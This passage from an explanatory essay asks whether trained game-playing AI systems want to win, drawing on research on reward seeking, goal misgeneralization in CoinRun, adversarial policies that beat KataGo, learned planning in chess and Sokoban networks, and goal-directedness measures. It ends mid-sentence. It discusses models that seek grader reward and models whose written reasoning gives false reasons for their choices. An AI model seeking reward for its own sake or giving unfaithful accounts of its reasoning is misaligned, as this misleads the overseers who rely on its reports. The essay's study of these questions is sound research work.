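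Poker offers cases with less human influence. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Top players had avoided such "overbets" because they considered them bad play, but Libratus's overbets left its opponents unsure whether it had the best possible hand or nothing. Its successor Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at tables of six. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes how Pluribus computed a basic strategy by self-play, without any human games. After each practice hand, it worked out how much its other options would have earned and raised the probability of those that would have earned more. During real games, it refined this strategy by searching ahead from the current situation.

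In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of about 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. After only calling in one betting round, it opened the betting in the next far more often than professionals do, a habit that poker lore treats as a mistake. Since it had no human games to learn from, it can't have copied its bluffs from people. Before each action it computed how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not give its cards away, and then acted on the hand it held. It did not decide to bluff by looking at its cards and forming a plan to mislead. Its bluffs served the aim of winning chips because its makers wrote that aim into the calculation.

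Resemblance to human play is also weak evidence of copying. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned without human games. David Silver, who led the work, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that during 40 days of training it found the corner sequences that Go players had developed over many centuries. It later replaced some of them with its own. Someone who saw only games from the middle of training could easily have concluded that it had learned from human games.

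### From "trained to win" to "wants to win"

The step from training to wanting seems natural: if every adjustment to a player made it better at winning, then winning must be what it is after. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner attacked this step in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument depends on where reward enters the mathematics. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training changes a network's parameters θ after each action by

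Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

R is the reward, α is a small constant, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. As with the reward-trained habits in the Munich example, R shapes the network but isn't used when the network chooses a move. Training leaves in place whatever computation happened to precede the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins. Pressing the button strengthens those computations, but it need not train the robot to seek button presses. Likewise, a chess network rewarded for checkmate may acquire a strong tendency to bring its pieces near an exposed king without representing winning at all. Turner doesn't rule out that a network could come to aim at reward, but he argues that this would be a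 particular result of training and needs its own evidence.

The argument is weaker against a player like Diplodocus. Each time it moves, it searches for orders with a high predicted score, so an estimate of reward affects its choice. But this would count as goal pursuit because of the search rather than the training.

One reply to Turner, made in the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, is that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that achieves outcomes, which means reasoning about consequences. A commenter answers that designers can also reward the means, for instance by counting a good outcome only when acceptable reasoning led to it. In an ordinary game, however, the reward usually depends on the result alone, so the reply to Turner has some weight there. It gives a reason to expect that a player facing many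 new situations will calculate consequences, but it does not settle which consequences the player will care about.

#### Winning the wrong thing

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how this can go wrong. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained players on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the players still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

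Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the player keeps its skill in new situations but directs it at something other than what earned the reward. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end took the same moves and earned the same reward, so a player could win every level without learning to seek the coin. When the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the players ignored it much less often.

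The name may still be misleading, because the player may not be pursuing a goal at all. A player that aims for the end of the level runs to the right, but so does one that only has a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. Only the first pursues a goal by the definition used here, and the two behave the same in levels that always end on the right. CoinRun does show that a player can be trained successfully to get coins without coming to aim for them.

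The result extends beyond one game. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting players in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They attribute the players' behavior there partly to salient features. In CoinRun, the end of the level may have been easier to learn from than the coin.

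The same ambiguity exists in board games, but it is harder to see. A Diplomacy player that is rewarded for supply centres as well as for victory, as the self-play DipNet was, could come to value centres for their own sake. In most positions this would not affect its play, because taking centres is how a player wins. The difference would show when taking one more centre would frighten the other surviving players into uniting against it. A player interested only in the final result would not take that centre.

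#### Losing like a beginner

Superhuman Go programs fail in a different way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings stronger than any human. Ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent, so it was not winning by playing good Go. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A human expert learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness.

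KataGo can throw away games like this while still trying to win. It searches for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, but in these positions its estimates are badly wrong. The defeats show a gap in its skill, where self-play had given it too little practice. In CoinRun, by contrast, the player kept its skill but lacked the intended aim. Both players did something absurd in an unfamiliar situation, so absurd play alone isn't enough to tell whether a player's skill or its aim has failed.

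A model trained to win may learn to beat only the kind of player it trained against. The opponent won nearly every game against a superhuman program but lost to amateurs, because it had learned from reward to beat only that program. BRBot has a milder form of this limitation. Its training made it good against human clones, and its lead shrank when the pool contained other kinds of player.

#### What reward selects

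Whether reward makes a player want to win thus depends on which of its tendencies reward happens to strengthen. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, gives a way to calculate this. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each action by its reward w and rescales. The average level s of some trait among the player's actions then changes by

Δs = Cov(w, s) / w̄,

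where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far reward and the trait rise and fall together, and w̄ is the average reward. Imagine that 30% of a Diplomacy player's orders support a foreign unit, and that those orders earn 0.3 on average while the rest earn 0.2. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 and the average reward is 0.23, so support rises by about 9 percentage points, to 39%.

The calculation does not depend on why the supporting orders earned more. Support may have brought in allies, or the player may have tended to give support in positions where it was already doing well and chose good orders for its other units. Training makes the habit more common in either case. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on small language models by basing reward on a hidden quality of each answer and giving the answers a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became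 more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very well. A game-playing model might therefore acquire a generous or aggressive style through training even if that style contributed nothing to its wins.

If none of a model's actions displays a trait, that trait has zero covariance with reward, so training can't make it more common, however much reward it would earn. The anchor policy in piKL imposes the same limit. The limit applies to motives as well as moves. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model's exploration determines which motivations the reward function ever evaluates. Motivations here are internal features that guide behaviour, with no claim that the model feels anything. Reward can strengthen reasoning about how to win only if the model sometimes reasons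 that way, as a language model trained on human writing probably will.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace qualitative arguments, such as the dispute between Turner and his critics, with measurements. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

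Training on a variety of games can favor a general strategy over habits that work in only one game. If a model plays 1,000 training games of Diplomacy, every game can reinforce a habit that is useful only in Diplomacy. If it instead plays ten games each of 100 different kinds, only ten games can reinforce that habit, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the strategy "find out what scores here and do it". *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking reasoning that starts out very rare can dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The toy model is deliberately simple, so it shows only that this could happen.

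On this view, the inference "trained to win, so it wants to win" is least convincing for a specialist that has practised a single game, because it can win through habits suited to that game. The inference is more plausible for a language model trained on a great many tasks, although such a model might come to seek a high score from its grader and win games only as a means to that. Researchers have tried to detect reward-seeking by giving models different beliefs about what their graders like, with mixed results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3 an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

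## Whether a player looks ahead

A player that chooses moves for their effects needs some way to estimate those effects. The most familiar way is look-ahead, which means computing possible future moves and using them to choose the present one. A player that predicts its opponent's reply but then makes the move it would have made anyway is not looking ahead in this sense.

The main alternative to looking ahead is to recognise patterns in the current position that have usually preceded success. In a chess puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens a line to the black king, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player could find the knight move by looking ahead to the capture and the checkmate, or by recognising a pattern, since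 giving up a knight on that square often works when the king is stuck in the corner and a rook can reach the open line.

If the position also has a black bishop that can drop back and block the rook's check, the sacrifice fails. A player that computes Black's replies can discover this even if it has never seen such a bishop. A player that relies on patterns will misjudge the sacrifice unless its patterns cover this kind of defence.

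Look-ahead is less demanding than search because it can follow a single line of play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value.

### Planning is not the same as having a goal

A navigation app plans a route to whatever address its user types in. The essay *What's General-Purpose Search* calls this property retargetability. Anyone can redirect a general-purpose search process by giving it a different goal from a fairly wide class, so evidence that a system searches doesn't show what it is searching for.

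A system can also serve an aim without planning. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by comparing the temperature with a setting, without forecasting how the room will warm up. Some games allow the same kind of play. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four, so 20 counters, then 16, and so on down to zero. Whoever devised this method had to think about later turns, but a player can follow it by doing one small sum per turn. If the rules change so that taking the last counter loses, a first player who keeps using the method will lose every game.

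### Why strong moves are not enough

Without the engine's search, Leela Chess Zero's network chooses a move by assigning a probability to each legal move in a single pass. It still has a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. Jenner and colleagues point out that either look-ahead or a large store of rules of thumb could explain this strength.

One network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban solves more levels if it gets extra computing steps before its first move. The extra steps may give it time to plan, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that other mechanisms might produce the same improvement. Researchers have therefore turned to the networks' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

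### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment of this kind concerns the present position, not future moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue game records. The model received only lists of squares, with no board or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so nobody in its data was trying to win.

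The move this version rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one opening, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from the network's activations. Their best probe misjudged the state of a square (black, white or empty) only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They needed this comparison because a powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself. These probes were fairly complex, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that much simpler, linear ones also work if they classify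 discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven families of language model and also finds support for an internal board.

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted legal moves changed to match. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked equally well for boards that cannot arise in legal play. The model was therefore using its internal board to predict moves.

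A model needs something like this board representation to look ahead, but having one doesn't mean that it does. Othello-GPT can represent the current position accurately and predict legal moves from it without computing any later position. It also doesn't need the goal of winning, which had no influence on the random games it learned from.

### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of future moves inside Leela's network, which had learned by copying the results of an earlier version's search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can study one square at a time.

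They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since pattern recognition may be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. In the knight sacrifice, the third move is rook to h4.

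The researchers' main technique is activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra or missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, to isolate what made Leela better. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. If the winning move became much less probable, the replaced activations must have held information that the choice depended on. The method can only detect information that differs between the two boards, so the results depend on which changes the researchers make.

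The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move (log(p/(1 − p)) for a move of probability p) by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the landing square of the first move and the square they had changed. The most influential of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

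They next traced where this information went. The network contains 360 attention heads, components that carry information from one square's activations to another's. One head often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Look-ahead requires a link in this direction, because the future move has to influence the choice of the present one. Setting this single connection to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

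Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers blocked the moving piece's heads from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

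Together these results strongly suggest that the network looks ahead in some positions. How often it does so in ordinary games remains unknown, because Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the original puzzles and chose them to be hard to solve by recognizing patterns. In most of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

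*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared the two. Cruz also found signs that the network represents more distant moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, but better than a probe on an untrained network.

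The head that links the third move to the first also links the fifth move to the first in some puzzles. It responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs early or late in the line. But the network's behaviour depends heavily on the type of position. In three-move puzzles, this head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate than when it doesn't. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

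A sceptic could explain much of this by patterns that span several moves. If the network has learned that the knight sacrifice works when a rook can safely reach h4, it needs information about h4, and disturbing that information will spoil its choice even if it never computes a sequence of moves. However, the same heads do similar work across many positions and at several distances into the future, which would be surprising if the network had only a long list of separate tricks. Still, a method as general as a chess engine's search should not depend so much on which squares the pieces land on. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and suggests testing it on positions absent from its training data or on chess with slightly different rules. A general method should cope with such changes better than stored patterns.

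### Solutions the network finds but does not play

Leela's network sometimes computes a winning move and then plays another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, researchers converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, which show what the network would play if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them to study. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those checkmates take the player only two moves.

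They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found much the same pattern. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that the network solves. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Leela's network has a second output that estimates the result of the game. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, that output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move that the network's move probabilities favored.

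The late layers tend to favour safe play, such as protecting the king and dealing with the opponent's threats. To test whether this causes the mistakes, the researchers steered the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it ran. When steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety evidently influences these choices. But in a separate set of puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer. The steering therefore seems to make the network play more boldly in general, as well as removing an obstacle to solutions it has already found.

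The training objective does not explain the network's preference for safe moves in these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network had apparently carried over a habit that is sensible in most games to positions where it is wrong. A bad move is therefore weak evidence that a player cannot look ahead, and a network that does look ahead may not play the move it finds.

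### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban provides a more direct test, because researchers can change a network's plan and see where it moves. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies learned by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of the game. It runs through its layers three times before each move.

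Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. When these predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra computation steps before moving. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one.

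The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They steered its activations towards "never" on the squares of the short route and towards the right direction for the first step of the long one, but did not steer the rest of the long route. When they did this in the final layer, the network pushed the box along the long route and solved the level in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% when they used random directions of similar size. Similar edits to the player's own path worked in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random directions. The internal routes therefore guide the network's moves.

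Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on standard hard levels, probes can be much better at predicting moves than at changing them. A probe for the player's own direction scored 72.3 out of 100 for prediction, but using it to edit the activations changed the next action as intended only 7.1% of the time. The probe for the boxes' direction scored 86.4, and edits made with it had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. They also did not find a stored value for each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines a plan but does not search in the full sense of comparing several plans and picking the best.

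*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, explains how it builds its plans. Separate sets of activations, called path channels, represent moves in particular directions. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The connections between channels extend each route a little at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Removing the stored information from the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

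The network's training reward included a small penalty for every step, so a planner that scored routes by this reward would give longer routes lower scores. But the path channels do not record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They present the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

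The evidence that the Sokoban network plans is very good. Its goal is harder to test. *Searching for Goals* notes that the Sokoban environment makes it infeasible to give the network a different target and see whether its plan changes to match. Researchers have had more success with a maze-solving agent, whose behaviour changed when they edited an internal feature related to its goal.

### What a language model writes before it moves

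Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a move. In Diplomacy, a model may list its neighbours' likely orders, compare two attacks and settle on one. Readers can then see possible future moves in the text, without using a probe.

A model can also do part of a calculation in the text it writes, because it reads that text back and can use an early result in a later step. Its fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can perform for each word, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes such reasoning as a search over possible chains of thought, after which reinforcement learning trains the model on the chains that succeeded. This training does not directly reward the model for accurately explaining why it chose its answer.

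Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model would attack Munich however strong Germany was there, because its prompt demands aggression. If the model writes that it is attacking because Germany is weak there, the explanation is false, even if the attack is good and the argument sensible. A model can easily produce such an explanation because its training data contain many arguments that people wrote to justify decisions they had already made.

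The text may also leave out influences inside the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies in which researchers could read a correct answer from a language model's intermediate layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user overrode it in later layers.

Experimenters can test written reasoning, much as they test activations, by removing or changing it. If the model still attacks Munich without the written argument, the move did not depend on that text, although the model may do the same calculation internally. Experimenters can also change a step, for example from "Germany will leave Munich empty" to "Germany will defend Munich with two units", and let the model continue. If it now attacks elsewhere, that sentence affects its choice, but the choice may also depend on things the model never wrote down. If it attacks Munich anyway, it may have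 ignored the sentence or recognised it as a mistake.

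## Attributing a goal because it predicts the moves

Spectators and opponents usually can't examine a player's activations, so they watch its moves and credit it with a goal when that helps them predict what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. He held that a system really does have those beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behavior well enough. If he is right, a long record of play that the strategy predicts well can establish that a program wants to win, whatever mechanism produces its moves.

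### Dennett's chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics to trace the electrical inputs through the hardware, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. An opponent who takes the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that they run as intended. Even in 1971, the best programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The third way is to assume that the computer knows the position and aims at checkmate, work out the most rational move, and expect the computer to play it.

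The prediction is seldom exact. A later paper, *True Believers* (1981), estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If there are 30 legal moves, narrowing them to six makes a guess five times as likely to be right.

Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. Supposing that the computer knows the position and wants to win predicts its moves reliably.
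2. No other practicable method predicts them as well.
3. A system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety has beliefs and desires in the full sense.
4. So the computer wants to win.

The 1971 paper defends only the first two premises. It concludes that an opponent benefits from treating the computer as if it had desires, and that calling them desires or something else makes no difference to the prediction. The third premise comes from the 1981 paper, and someone who accepts the first two can still reject it.

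One objection is that the third premise attributes goals to too many things. A lecturer can perfectly predict what a lectern will do by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so the attribution adds nothing. Some such restriction is necessary. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats a system as having a goal if its behaviour is the best way to achieve some kind of success in the environment it supposedly believes it is in. The paper proves that every system fits at least one such description, though possibly a trivial one. For instance, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

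Another objection, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that predictive usefulness depends on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need beliefs and desires to predict people. Prediction without them is already possible for a game program, since anyone with the files can run a second copy and see what it plays. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order the same 500 shares with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market responds to the order they all convey. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

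The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a further condition, that the goal should unite behavior that an account of the mechanism would not. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and the goal of getting food unites them where a purely physiological account is unlikely to. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because the same mechanism closes the switch every time. A chess player that wins by sacrifices, traps and patient endgames seems to meet it easily, even if the player is a clone of strong players. But "plays what those players would have played" also unites the clone's varied wins, and it covers the clone's characteristic blunders, which the goal of winning does not.

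The stance has become more attractive as AI systems have started to act on their own. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also wants definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure whether a system has them. Two groups of researchers have proposed such definitions by stating Dennett's prediction test mathematically.

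### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent description names a utility function and supposes that the system usually takes the best action for it, with occasional mistakes. Each description gives some probability to the actions that the observer has seen. The device descriptions together give them

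P(actions | device) = Σ_d w_d × P(actions | d),

where the weights w_d form the prior, which states how plausible each description was before the observations. The agent descriptions have a matching sum over goals. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)).

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons, while a device chose each step based on the last move and the kind of square in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. When it took 66 steps to make a trip that needed only 36, they still favoured an agent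 by nearly 100,000 to one, so a player need not be good to look like an agent. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path far better than any of the four goals, even though avoiding walls might have seemed to be its goal.

On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The path looked like a device's when the agent descriptions had to keep a single goal throughout, but like an agent's once they could switch goals. Similarly, if a Diplomacy player gave up an attack on Germany to attack Italy, the play would look mechanical to an observer who considered only the goal "conquer Germany" but purposeful to one who allowed the target to change.

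The result also depends on the prior. A natural choice gives a description of n bits the weight 2^(−n), so a description ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. But a programmer can turn any agent description into a device by including the planning in the program, which adds only a fixed number of bits. The evidence can therefore favour an agent only up to a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. If the prior also penalises slow computation, the penalty applies to a device's planning but not to an agent's, and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. They present the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge.

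They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. This network plays at a high level even without the program's search. They call the network entirely reactive, but say that it may still strongly invite the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

The short description predicts a move only for someone who can work out which moves win, and few people can do that at AlphaGo's level. Dennett admits that a prediction about his chess computer may fail because the person making it is the weaker player. "It plays like a strong Go player" is about as short a description and may predict moves just as well. Even a network that only reacts, turning a position into a move in one pass, may compute consequences on the way, as Leela's chess network seems to do in some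 positions.

The grid test compared a goal with simple reflexes, but for a game-playing model the serious alternative is imitation. If the goal of winning gives a typical move a probability of 50% and imitation gives it 40%, then 40 moves multiply the odds in favour of the goal by 1.25⁴⁰, or about 7,500. Bayes' rule can therefore distinguish the two explanations when they predict different moves. If they always give the same probability to the move played, the odds stay at their prior value however many games the observer watches.

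### Scoring a mouse

The second formal version gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's goal-directedness as how well one can predict its actions by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the accuracy of those predictions with that of random guesses.

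Since a clumsy player may have a goal too, they don't suppose that the system optimises perfectly. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × Q(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(b, s)),

where Q(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and b runs over the available actions. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. If there are n actions, the score of a policy π is

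MEG(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where E_π is the average over what the system actually does and log is the natural logarithm. The calculation finds the β that predicts the system best and subtracts the result of guessing at random. When there are several decisions, the score adds up their contributions, and the policies also take later decisions into account.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese. It can see which, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 80%, which requires

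e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8,

so β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because half the β then gives the same policy. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always takes it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to happen by chance. By this measure, a chess player that always plays the worst move is as goal-directed as one that always plays the best. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores from long and short games are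 not directly comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid where wind sometimes pushes the player towards a cliff. As they made an optimal player's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area but kept the player optimal, its score for the goal of reaching that area also fell. More policies would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the player was trying to get there. Wins against poor opponents are weak evidence for the same reason. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that best fitted the moves. The player always headed for the nearest part of the target area, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the goal of reaching any part of it.

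The choice of what to measure can also make the score meaningless. Any player that never varies its moves gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making those moves. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about results, such as where the player ends up.

### What a copy scores

MacDermott and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but under the definition a perfect copy of a goal-pursuing player has the same score as the original, because in a given environment the score depends only on the policy. If a second mouse has learned to reproduce the first one's choices, it also goes to the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19, even if the cheese affects it only as a cue to what the first mouse did. Orseau and colleagues' probability is also the same for a copy, since it depends on the observed moves and the prior.

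Dennett could accept this and say that the copy has the goal too. His 1981 paper also argues that prediction constrains what a system is like inside. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank equally well, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, far fewer internal arrangements would produce all the right behaviour. Dennett himself called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", and this reply is weaker for a program that processes only chess positions than for a language model that plays chess, negotiates and books flights.

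Another response is to look at more than the policy. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of whether a system's internal states change as beliefs about hidden facts should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. A copy that produced the right moves from states that didn't behave like beliefs would fail this test.

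Second, sharpening a copy by lowering its sampling temperature raises its MEG score without giving it a new aim. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy of the 80% mouse goes to the cheese 94% of the time and scores 0.47. As the temperature approaches zero, its score approaches 0.69. In the formula, halving the temperature of π_β has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't use the score to tell whether a player cares more about the result or samples its moves less randomly.

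The score is still correct as a comparison with random play, since a sharpened copy's moves are less like random play. For game-playing models, a clone would be a more useful baseline. An observer could build this comparison from the piKL formula in the Diplomacy research, which becomes π_β with β = 1/λ when the anchor policy plays every move equally often. The observer would instead use a clone of human players as the anchor, set at whatever temperature predicts best, and measure how much the payoffs improve its predictions. A sharpened copy of those players would then score zero. A player such as Diplodocus, which built German fleets where people build armies, could score well above zero if its departures from human habit had better expected results. The comparison still could not distinguish a goal-pursuing player from a perfect copy of it.

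### Ability and effort

A low score has more than one explanation. A weak chess player who tries hard to win and a strong one who doesn't bother may play equally badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

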